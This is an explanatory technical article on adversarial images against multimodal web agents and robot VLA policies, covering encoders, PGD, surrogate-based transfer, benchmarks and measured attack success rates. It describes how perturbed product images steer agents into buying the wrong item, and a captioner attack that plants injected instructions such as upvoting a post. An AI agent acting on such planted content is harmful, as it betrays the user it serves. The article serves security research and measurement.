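# Adversarial images against multimodal web agents and vision-language-action robot policies

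## How a web agent or robot turns an image into an action

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misreads it. Research on such images goes back to about 2013, and for years it dealt mostly with classifiers, which only label photographs. A wrong label does little harm until something acts on it, but web agents and robots act on the images they receive. A web agent is a program that takes screenshots of webpages and clicks, types and buys on a user's behalf. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and moves a robot arm. A misleading image may cause a web agent to order the wrong product or a robot to close its gripper on empty air.

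Web agents and robots process images in much the same way until the last stage. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small network called the projector converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. The last stage then produces a browser command for a web agent or motor commands for a robot. An error that begins in the encoder can therefore lead to a wrong action in either system.

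### From pixels to vectors

Much of this literature begins with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained two networks from scratch, one that maps an image to a vector and one that maps a text to a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of n pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and compares every image with every text. Training minimizes a loss that falls when the n true pairs have high cosine similarity, meaning that their vectors point in similar directions, and the n² − n mismatched pairs have low similarity. CLIP learns about objects such as dogs and armchairs from the captions, without a predefined list of categories.

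SigLIP keeps this design but changes the loss. CLIP uses a softmax loss, which normalizes each image-text pair's score against the other texts and images in the batch. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaces this with a separate yes-or-no classification of whether each image and text belong together. Each pair's loss no longer depends on the rest of the batch, which saves memory and gave better results at batch sizes below about 16,000. For someone attacking the encoder, this change probably matters less than what the two losses have in common. Both train the encoder to place ordinary web images near their captions, but neither trains it to keep an image's vector stable when someone shifts the pixels by a few brightness levels in the worst possible direction.

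SigLIP and the later versions of CLIP are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The network cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of side P, which makes HW/P² squares. Researchers call these squares "patches", but "tiles" avoids confusion with adversarial patches. The network multiplies each tile's pixels by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the tile's position. It then passes the results through many layers of self-attention. In every layer, each tile's vector takes in information from every other tile's, so a small sticker in one corner of the image can shift the vectors of tiles on the far side.

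CLIP reduces all this to one vector per image, which is enough for matching captions. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes image features as input, usually keeps one vector per tile. PaliGemma, a small open VLM from Google, is a useful example because it is also used inside a robot. Its encoder is a 400-million-parameter SigLIP. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) resize every image to a fixed square. The encoder outputs 256 vectors at 224 pixels a side, 1,024 at 448 and 4,096 at 896. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) gives the same encoder's tile size as 14 pixels a side, so a 224-pixel square has 16 tiles a side, or 256 in total.

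PaliGemma's projector is a single matrix multiplication that gives each image vector the same length as the word vectors used by Gemma, the language model. Beyer and colleagues tried more elaborate projectors and found no clear advantage. The 256 projected vectors go in front of the text, and the language model processes image and words as one sequence. It never receives the pixels, so if the encoder produces vectors for a towel that resemble those for a blanket, the language model can't use the original image to correct the error.

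### One step of a web agent

Suppose a user asks a web agent for the cheapest red blanket in an online shop. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens next into four stages, which fit most current agents.

1. The software around the model takes a screenshot and builds a list of the elements that the agent could act on, each with an identifier such as a number.
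2. The VLM receives the request, the screenshot and the list. It writes a free-form answer that names a next action, often with a reason, for example that element 21 matches the product.
3. A parser pulls the command out of that answer, here "Click [21]", and throws the rest away.
4. The software looks up which element carries the number 21 and sends the click to the browser. The page changes, and the loop starts again.

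Designs differ mainly in how they build the list. Some draw numbered boxes on the screenshot, while others use the accessibility tree, a simplified text outline of the page used by screen readers and other assistive software. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) draws the boxes with a script that labels every interactive element, and gives its agents twelve actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling, switching tabs and stopping with an answer. It uses element numbers instead of (x, y) screen coordinates because many VLMs of the time had not been trained to point that precisely. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test suite, supplies each page as both a tree and a screenshot.

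Three features of this loop make an attack harder than the blanket example suggests. The text in the element list comes from the page's code, so altering a picture doesn't change it, and a product title that reads "blue towel" can contradict the encoder's output. The parser in stage three keeps only the command, so an altered image may change everything the model writes about a product without changing where it clicks. Element numbers can also change between page loads, as Han and colleagues point out. If element 21 becomes element 17, an image that pushes the model towards "21" will push it towards somebody else's product.

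### One step of a robot policy

A robot policy has no parser that an attack must get past, and it usually has no second description of the scene. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the policy that most of the attack research uses as a reference point, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. At each step, the model takes one camera image of 224 × 224 pixels and one instruction. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives its history length as a single frame, the current one, so earlier, clean frames cannot offset an altered one. But a change that appears in only one frame influences only one small movement, so an attacker wants a change that stays in view.

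OpenVLA sends the image through two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, and the developers credit it with better spatial reasoning. For each tile, the model joins the two encoders' output vectors end to end. A two-layer projector then passes the result to Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

OpenVLA controls a robot arm with seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Its language model, Llama 2, outputs tokens, the word fragments in its vocabulary, so each number has to be represented by a token. The developers took each number's range in the training data, trimmed the most extreme one per cent at both ends, and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. They then overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary, one for each bin. To move the arm, the model outputs seven of these tokens and the software converts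 them back into a command, about six times a second on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Representing actions this way also helps an attacker, because each number is now a choice among 256 classes and methods for fooling classifiers apply with little change.

The OpenVLA team fine-tuned the encoders on robot data and reported that this was crucial to good performance. The SigLIP inside OpenVLA is therefore a modified copy of the public one.

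π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, produces its actions quite differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, started from PaliGemma, so the encoder is again SigLIP. They added an "action expert", a separate set of 300 million parameters that handles movement. The model takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles. It outputs a chunk of 50 future actions at once, as continuous numbers with no bins. At π0's top control rate of 50 actions a second, one chunk covers a second of movement.

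The action expert learns through flow matching. During training, researchers blend a recorded chunk of actions with random noise in a random proportion and teach the network to output the direction from the noise to the recorded actions, given the images and the instruction. In operation, the model starts from pure noise and turns it into a chunk of actions in ten steps, with the network computing a new direction for each step. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes π0 and its successor π0.5 this way and notes that running the action expert repeatedly adds delay. The images need processing only once because the model can store that part of the computation and reuse it in all ten steps, so a mistake by the encoder affects every step.

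### What attackers change and what they know

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixel values in all or part of an image. The perturbation budget limits its size, usually through an ℓ∞ bound, which caps the change to any single value but not the number of values changed. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound of 16/256, so no colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 256 levels.

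An adversarial patch has a budget of area. Inside a limited region the attacker may paint anything, and the result is plainly visible, but it can go through a printer and onto a table. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, write the patched image as

x_adv = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ T(δ)

where x is the clean image, δ the patch, T a random change of angle and position, and M a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. When one patch has to work across many images, tasks or positions, it is a universal patch. It is worth reading the sizes in these papers with some care. Both Wu and colleagues and Pang and colleagues cite a figure of about 5% of the image, but in the web attack that is the share of the screenshot whose pixels may shift slightly, and in the robot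 attack it is the share that the attacker repaints outright.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker cannot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two black-box methods. The attacker can query the model and learn from its outputs, or can optimise the image on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the victim. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. The surrogate may be a standalone encoder such as CLIP, another robot policy, or the victim's ancestor model, meaning the public VLM that its developers fine-tuned to create it.

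An attacker may also have white-box access during only one phase of an attack. Han and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the agent's code and model while computing the adversarial image. Once the agent is running, the attacker controls only that one image on someone else's website and does not know what the user will ask for.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to cause one chosen wrong outcome, such as putting a particular product in the basket, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the system fails in any way. Lu and colleagues chose the untargeted setting for their robot patches. This setting is easier because an arm can miss a bowl in many more ways than it can carry out the specific action an attacker wants.

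### Computing the altered pixels

Training a network means holding the images fixed and adjusting the parameters so that the loss goes down. The standard attack turns this around. It holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss goes up. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction (brighter or darker) that raises the loss. The attacker moves each value a small fixed amount in that direction, pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write in essence as

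xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α the step size, L the loss, θ the fixed parameters and y the correct answer. sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient value, and Π pulls the image back within the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step as large as the whole budget. For a targeted attack, y becomes the attacker's chosen answer and the step is reversed to lower the loss.

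PGD is well regarded partly because of an experiment in the same paper. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They did not prove this, and their networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, which are very different from a web agent. Later attacks use the same gradient steps but replace the loss with one closer to the attacker's goal, such as the distance between clean and altered feature vectors, or the probability of the tokens that make up a click command.

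An image that fools a network as a digital file often stops fooling it when photographed from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with expectation over transformation, which applies randomly sampled rotations, lighting changes and noise at every step and optimises the average result. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed this way, and a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

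### Two benchmarks and two kinds of score

Most of the web experiments use VisualWebArena or borrow from it. It consists of three websites that researchers can run on their own machines: a shop and a forum, which Koh and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark called WebArena, and a classified ads site, which they added. They wrote 910 tasks for these sites, all of which require some understanding of images. Scripts determine whether the agent succeeded, for instance by checking whether the latest order contains the right product. In 2024 the best agent completed 16.4% of the tasks and people completed 88.7%. In November 2026 Kerboua and colleagues tested agents on their own 300 tasks and reported a success rate of 62.3% for the two best, one running GPT 6.1 Sol and the other Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but agents have improved a lot,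 and attack results from 2024 concern much weaker ones.

The robot counterpart is LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks designed for studying how robots learn one task after another. Attack papers mostly use it just to test how well a robot performs tasks. They run four suites of ten tasks: Spatial (which of two identical bowls to pick up), Object (which item to pick up), Goal (what to do with it) and Long (several actions in a row). The simulator records success when every condition listed for the task holds, such as the bowl being on the plate.

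A policy can score well on LIBERO and still be brittle. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced 10,030 variants with seven kinds of ordinary, non-adversarial change, including a moved camera, different lighting and a new background. One recent policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) drops from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% on the variants. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA scores 15.6% on the variants overall and 0.8% on those where the camera has moved. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports models falling from above 90% to 0.0% when objects, positions and instructions change. Because such policies fail so easily, a comparison is needed to show that an adversarial patch caused a failure.

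This is the main reason the two common scores can't be compared directly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Task success rate is the share in which the robot or agent finishes its own job, so a successful attack lowers it. Web studies also define ASR differently. Wu and colleagues check whether the attacker's goal holds when the agent has finished. They also keep only tasks an agent could solve without interference, and start each trial on a page where the altered image is visible. Han and colleagues look at the browser action the agent executes. If an agent clicks the wrong product and later recovers, the attack could count as a success under Han and colleagues' definition but a failure under Wu and colleagues'.

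As a control, Pang and colleagues pasted a plain grey square over 5% of the camera image given to OpenVLA, a robot policy, and its average task success on LIBERO fell from 68.75% to 48.15%. Random noise in the same place had about the same effect. How large the grey square's effect appears depends on the score used. It can be reported as a drop of 20.6 percentage points, a loss of 30% of the successes, or an attack success rate of 51.85%. The last score counts every failed trial as a success for the attack, although nearly a third of all trials would have failed without the square.

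## How a perturbation optimised on CLIP carries over to other models

An adversarial perturbation gets its effect from the number of colour values that shift together, not from hiding part of the scene as a grey square does.

### Many small changes that add up

A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Suppose an encoder computed a score for "blanket" by multiplying each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. An attacker could raise every number with a positive weight and lower every number with a negative one by 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 16/256 bound that Wu and colleagues used. Each change would add 0.0000625 to the score, for a total increase of about 9.4.

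Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out. The sum of n random signs is typically around √n, which is 388 here, so the score typically moves by about 0.024. The optimised changes move it nearly 400 times as far.

The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of transfer to a second encoder whose weights have the same size but different signs. If the two encoders' signs match at half of the inputs, as they would by chance, the attacker's image affects the second encoder no more than random noise does. If they match at 55% of the inputs, the score moves by a tenth of 9.4, or 0.94, which is about 39 times the effect of random noise. An image made on one model can therefore disturb another even if the two are not very alike.

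Unlike a weighted sum, a real encoder responds to each pixel in a way that depends on the other pixels. The best direction therefore changes as the image changes, and projected gradient descent has to recompute it at every step. Real weights also differ in size, and a pixel that is already white can't get any brighter. The encoder outputs a vector rather than a single number, and attacks usually compare it with other vectors by cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1. A weighted sum also leaves out the language model, which may give the same answer even though the image vectors have changed.

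### Towards one text and away from another

Wu and colleagues wanted to mislead models whose parameters they did not have. They took four public CLIP encoders as surrogates and looked for the change δ to a product image x that maximises

Σᵢ [ cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Gᵢ(z)) − cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Gᵢ(z⁻)) ]

while no colour value moves by more than the budget. Fᵢ is the image encoder of the i-th CLIP model and Gᵢ is its text encoder. The adversarial text z describes what the attacker wants the victim to see, and the negative text z⁻ describes what the attacker wants it to stop seeing. A seller of blue towels might choose "a red blanket" for z and "a blue towel" for z⁻. The first term then rewards an image vector that moves closer to "a red blanket", and the second penalises one that stays close to "a blue towel".

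Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one, so the expression in brackets equals the dot product of the image vector with the difference between the two text vectors. In each encoder, the attack therefore pushes the image vector in the direction from one text vector to the other, and whatever the two texts have in common largely cancels out.

An attacker could use only one of the terms. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, argue against only pushing an image away from its true description. They think that a push without a target leaves the altered image too close to unaltered ones, so their attack also pulls it towards mismatched texts. They developed the attack for models that match images with captions, but the argument applies equally to Wu and colleagues'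 objective.

Wu and colleagues adapted their method from a 2023 attack on Google's Bard chatbot, in which any wrong description of the image counted as a success. Their attack had to produce a chosen description, and they report that optimising the image at a reduced resolution was essential. When a web agent used GPT-4o to caption the altered product images, 38% of the captions pointed towards the attacker's goal.

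### Why attackers use several encoders

In the linear example, each encoder's pattern of signs can be split into a part it shares with other encoders and a part of its own. An attacker with one surrogate follows both parts, but only the shared part helps against other models. When the attacker sums over several surrogates, their individual parts partly cancel and the shared part adds up. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes the same problem in real networks, where an update direction with a strong surrogate-specific component can fool the surrogate but be unstable on other models.

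*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that perturbations transfer better when they are optimised on several CLIP surrogates with random transformations of the image. The attack is untargeted, so it succeeds when the victim's caption no longer fits the original picture. With one CLIP surrogate, it succeeded on 16.6% of images against GPT-4o and 12.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Doubling the budget raised neither rate above about 20%. With three CLIP surrogates and random transformations during optimisation, the rates rose to 80.0% and 66.8%. The paper introduces the extra surrogates and the transformations at the same time, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

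Using more surrogates does not always make an attack more successful. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on ten commercial models. M-Attack, a 2025 method that uses three CLIP surrogates and matches only their final outputs, succeeded 36.2% of the time on average. The paper's own O-Attack reached 77.1% with the same three surrogates, while another attack reached 64.6% with five, including DINOv2 and a small VLM.

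O-Attack differs from M-Attack mainly in the objective it optimises on the surrogates. Nie and colleagues fed 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models and two open VLMs and compared which photographs each layer placed near each other. Surrogate and victim were not most alike at the final layers, so O-Attack matches the target across a block of late layers. It also subtracts a penalty when the match varies across surrogates and across random crops of the image, which gives little credit to a perturbation that works very well on one encoder and badly on the rest.

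### From the surrogate's encoder to the victim's answer

Zhang and colleagues divide transfer into two steps. First, a perturbation made on the surrogate's encoder must also change the output of the victim's encoder, which may have a different tile size and different training data. Second, that change must get through the victim's projector and language model and alter the answer. They write the condition for success as

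L(M(f(I + δ)), T) ≠ y

where f, M and L are the victim's encoder, projector and language model, I is the image, T the prompt and y the correct answer. The surrogate doesn't appear in the formula because the attacker used it only to find δ.

The attack's success against LLaVA, an open VLM whose encoder is the CLIP model ViT-L/14, varied with the surrogate, the model on which the perturbation was optimised. On 1,000 photographs, the attack succeeded 55.4% of the time when the surrogate was that same encoder, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP model, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

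The 55.4% also shows that an attack can lose some of its effect at the second step. The surrogate and the victim's encoder were identical, so nothing could be lost between them, yet LLaVA still gave an acceptable caption for nearly half of the altered images. OpenFlamingo, another open VLM with a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, failed on 99.8%. OpenFlamingo is a much weaker model, which explains the difference better than how the two models pass images to their language models. In a separate test, it misclassified 54.0% of unaltered small photographs, against 7.2% for LLaVA.

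Zhang and colleagues suspected that attacks focus on the wrong parts of an image. They marked the most important fifth of the tiles for each model, then measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of tiles marked for both by the number marked for either. SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.156. LLaVA and its own encoder scored 0.112, almost exactly what two random choices of a fifth of the tiles would give (0.04/0.36, or 0.111). Attention maps are a rough guide to what a model relies on, but on this measure the parts of an image that matter most to an encoder have little to do with the parts the whole VLM uses to write its caption.

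A map built from a caption did better, with an overlap of 0.223 with LLaVA. It estimates how much each tile contributes to the match between the image and a short description. Covering the tiles it ranked highest damaged captions far more than covering the same number at random, so the Grounding-Driven Attack concentrates its changes on those tiles. It pushes the image vector away from those of the description and the unaltered image, and separately pushes the vectors of the tiles that belong to each noun phrase, such as "a brown dog", away from their original values.

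Concentrating the changes in important regions raised success on LLaVA from 48.8% to 55.4%, and on Qwen2.5-VL, which has an encoder of its own design, from 31.2% to 39.0%. But Zhang and colleagues treat their 8/255 budget as an average, letting important regions exceed it while the background stays below it. Most other papers use 8/255 as a hard cap.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o failed 43.0% of the time on questions about text in photographs when the attack used one surrogate model. It already failed 19.4% of the time on the unaltered photographs, so the perturbation accounts for roughly 24 percentage points.

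### Commercial models in 2026

Making a model misdescribe an image is much easier than making it give a chosen description. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 100 images, again with three CLIP surrogates. At a budget of 8/255, 61% of the images fooled GPT-4o, but only 20% produced the chosen description. At 16/255, the figures were 97% and 79%. Claude 3.5 was harder to steer. At 16/255, 67% of the images fooled it and 26% produced the chosen description.

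The two most recent tests cover newer models. Nie and colleagues published theirs in September 2026. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) introduced VISTA, which also tries to find the parts of an image that matter. VISTA hides one region after another, uses an open VLM to describe what is left, and concentrates the perturbation where hiding a region changes the description most. It optimises the perturbation on eight surrogate encoders, and in the version shown in the table below, the attacker never queries the victim.

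| Test | Budget | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16/255 | Description matches the chosen text | GPT-4o 79%, Gemini 2.0 67%, Claude 3.5 26% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8/255 on average | Caption no longer fits the original image | GPT-5.4 81.7%, GPT-4o 80.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | 16/255 | Caption scores above 0.5 for similarity to that of the target image | Grok 4.3 85.7%, Claude 4.6 81.6%, Gemini 3.1 80.9%, GPT-5.4 77.2% |
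| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 16/255 | Caption scores at least 0.3 for similarity to that of the target image | GPT-5 93%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% |

In all four tests, success meant a changed caption. None of these models clicked on anything or bought anything.

This table isn't a reliable basis for ranking the models. Both of the recent teams ran M-Attack for comparison, and their results put GPT and Claude in opposite orders. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that it succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nie and colleagues found 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's looser threshold may explain part of the gap for the GPT models, as may the change of version. The threshold can't explain the gap for Claude, where the stricter test produced the higher figure. Something in the set-up evidently matters a great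 deal, perhaps the choice of images, their resolution or the exact model.

A similarity of 0.3 is also a lenient standard. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked the captions for three keywords assigned to each target image. On GPT-5, 88% of the captions matched at least one keyword, but only 19% matched all three. An attacker who wants an agent to see some kind of blanket is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who needs it to see a red wool blanket of a certain size.

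Smaller perturbations also worked less often. Across six commercial models, Nie and colleagues' average success rate fell from 81.4% with a perturbation limit of 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. A model that reasons for longer still works from the same image vectors, and in one of the paper's examples the attack worked only when the model reasoned.

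Two of Nie and colleagues' other tests come closer to what an agent does. They asked six commercial models questions about altered photographs, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. They also had models check images for violence, sexual content and other unsafe material. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A moderation system could act directly on such verdicts, but the experiment measured only the verdicts themselves. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest GPT and Claude models in any of these tests, and both are older than GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which ran the best agents in Kerboua and colleagues' benchmark.

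### From a changed description to a changed choice

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, measured both captions and choices. Their attacker is an ordinary seller who can edit only the picture and text of one listing. To perturb the picture, they used 12 CLIP-type encoders at each step, drawn at random from a pool that included several SigLIP models. They give the pool size as 19 but list 20 encoders. They also averaged the gradient over random crops, because a perturbation tuned to one image size may stop working when the victim model resizes the picture. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

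Jiang and colleagues first tried to turn one object into another in six pairs, such as cat and dog or apple and orange, and asked each victim model for a neutral description of the image. The attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on Qwen-2.5VL, 65.8% on GPT-4o, 62.5% on GPT-4.1 and 30.0% on Mistral's open model Pixtral-Large. Success varied widely by pair, and on GPT-4.1 it ranged from 45% for bicycle and motorcycle to 95% for cat and dog. An attack also counted as a success if the description only dropped the original object, so these rates may overstate how often the models reported the target object.

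Jiang and colleagues gave agents a page of eight items that all suited the user's request and recorded how often the agent picked the attacker's. Random picking would give 12.5%. They changed only the item's picture, nudging it towards a popular search term such as "marble table". After the attack, GPT-4.1's selection rate went from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen-2.5-VL's from 6.5% to 25.3%. When they ran Wu and colleagues' four-encoder attack in the same test, GPT-4.1's rate went from 7.06% to 8.24% and Qwen's stayed at 4.71%.

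A method that changed most of GPT-4.1's descriptions in one test raised the rate at which it chose the item with the perturbed image by only seven percentage points in another. The tests used different images and target texts, so their results can't be compared exactly. But a smaller effect is to be expected in the second test, because the agent also reads the item's unaltered title and description, and seven other items meet the request.

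Changing the text had a larger effect than changing the picture. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the listing's description, using the victim's responses as feedback. In the shop, the GPT-4.1 agent then picked the item 67% of the time, and 71% when they altered the picture as well. For Qwen the figures were 33% and 41%. Each condition had 100 rounds, so chance could account for the four-point difference on GPT-4.1. With movie posters instead of products, GPT-4.1 picked the item 59% of the time with or without the altered picture.

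Altering the picture did not make the manipulation harder to spot either. Jiang and colleagues told a separate GPT-4.1 model that someone had manipulated one of the eight items and asked which. It identified the item 18.5% of the time when only the text had changed, 20.0% when only the picture had, and 26.0% when both had, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. An earlier attack that wrote praise into the item's name or description was detected at least 97% of the time.

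## One altered product image against a web agent built from several models

In the test by Jiang and colleagues, each trial ended when the agent picked one of eight items. An earlier study by Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) let the agent continue using the website, then checked whether the attacker's goal had been met. They first published it as *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, then expanded it into *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* for ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

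The agents in the study ran on four models from the first half of 2024 or earlier: a preview release of GPT-4V, the February version of Claude 3 Opus, an April preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the May version of GPT-4o.

### Two hundred tasks with two goals each

Wu and colleagues wrote VWA-Adv, a set of 200 tasks for VisualWebArena's three websites. Each task pairs a user's request with an attacker's separate goal. In one example, the user asks for the planter with the most plants, and a seller wants the agent to buy a different planter.

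The attacker can alter one image, which takes up less than 5% of the page's pixels, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The attacker cannot change the product description, the rest of the page or the user's request. Wu and colleagues argue that a seller has good reason to leave the description alone, because people notice altered text more easily than altered pixels.

The attacker has two kinds of goals. *Illusioning* makes the agent misread the page, for instance by taking a black phone to be white or a post to be at the top of the list. *Goal misdirection* gets the agent to do something the user never asked for, such as upvoting a post or writing a glowing review. In one template, the agent offers a seller a higher price when the user wanted a lower one.

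Some of the templates for illusioning goals cover details that product photographs don't normally show, such as the price, the number of reviews and the seller's email address. To achieve those goals, the attacker has to use the image to get false text into the agent's input.

### The agent as a graph

Many web agents consist of several models. In the study's standard design, a captioner describes each picture on the page. A VLM then uses these descriptions, the screenshot and the user's request to choose an action. Some agents add another model that judges their progress.

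Wu and colleagues' Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE) framework uses a graph to represent a web agent built from several models. Each component is a node, and an edge runs from it to any component that takes its output as input. An edge's weight is the share of trials in which the output it carries serves the attacker's goal.

Suppose an altered image leads the captioner to write an adversarial caption in 80% of trials, and the VLM acts on such a caption half the time. The edge from the captioner to the VLM then has a weight of 0.8. The edge from the VLM to the browser has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is also the ASR of the whole agent.

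An ASR of 40% could also come from a captioner that writes an adversarial caption in only 40% of trials and a VLM that acts on every one of them. The two agents would have the same ASR, but replacing the captioner would help the first more, and using a VLM that checks captions against the picture would help the second more. The edge weights show this difference and can be used to predict the effect of adding or removing a component.

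### Attacking the captioner

A shop page may show twenty small pictures, and captions for them can help the VLM considerably. Sending every picture to a large commercial model is slow and expensive, so developers often use a small open model as the captioner. In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues used LLaVA, whose parameters anyone can download.

The captioner attack takes advantage of those public parameters. The attacker picks a text z and searches for the change δ to the product image x that maximises

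log π(z | x + δ)

within the perturbation budget. Here π(z | x + δ) is the probability that the captioner, given the altered image, writes exactly the text z. This is ordinary projected gradient descent on a model the attacker has in full. Nothing has to transfer, because the agent uses the same captioner.

The text can be a plausible caption, such as "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass", or something no captioner would normally write. Wu and colleagues got LLaVA to produce instructions in capital letters for the agent to upvote a post or to report that a product was no longer available. Most of the examples in the paper matched the intended text word for word. The caption then enters the VLM's input as text next to the user's request, so the altered picture works as a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in content that a model processes for someone else.

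In the final version, the captioner attack succeeded 31% of the time against the GPT-4o agent and 67% of the time against the GPT-4V agent. The 2024 version also gives separate rates for the two kinds of goal.

| Attack and agent | ASR, 2025 version | Illusioning only, 2024 version | Misdirection only, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner attack, GPT-4V with captioner | 67% | 75% | 57% |
| Captioner attack, GPT-4o with captioner | 31% | 48% | 11% |
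| CLIP attack, GPT-4o writing its own captions | 19% | 34% | not reported |
| CLIP attack, GPT-4o without captions | 10% | 18% | not reported |

GPT-4o followed stray instructions much less often than GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the instruction hierarchy, a training method OpenAI had recently introduced to make models prioritize the user's and developer's instructions over any others. False product descriptions still misled GPT-4o in about half of the illusioning tasks, perhaps because a false caption contains no instruction for the model to reject.

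Once the agent had taken a wrong step, it often went on to complete the attacker's goal. In the illusioning tasks, the GPT-4V agent took the attacker's step 79% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal 75% of the time. For the Claude 3 Opus agent, the figures were 70% and 58%.

### Why the 67% is not a transfer result

The 67% in the paper's abstract came from the captioner attack, in which the attacker had the captioner's parameters. It measures how often GPT-4V acts on a false caption, so it is not evidence that perturbations transfer from public encoders to commercial models.

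Wu and colleagues had GPT-4V caption the altered images directly, and its captions were accurate 95% of the time and never matched the attacker's text. They also removed the external captioner from the agents and had the VLM write the captions instead. The same images then achieved the attacker's goal only 5% or 6% of the time on all four models. But when GPT-4V received both the image and the captioner's false text, it usually acted on the false text.

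*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists attacks on multimodal agents as either white-box or transferred, but gives the 67% figure without explaining that it depended on white-box access to a captioner. The attack can't be run in that form against an agent that has no captioner or one whose captioner's parameters are secret.

### What the CLIP attack achieved

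The study's evidence on transfer comes from the CLIP attack, which was optimised on four public encoders. Its attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o was 19% when the model captioned each picture itself and 10% when the agent had no captions.

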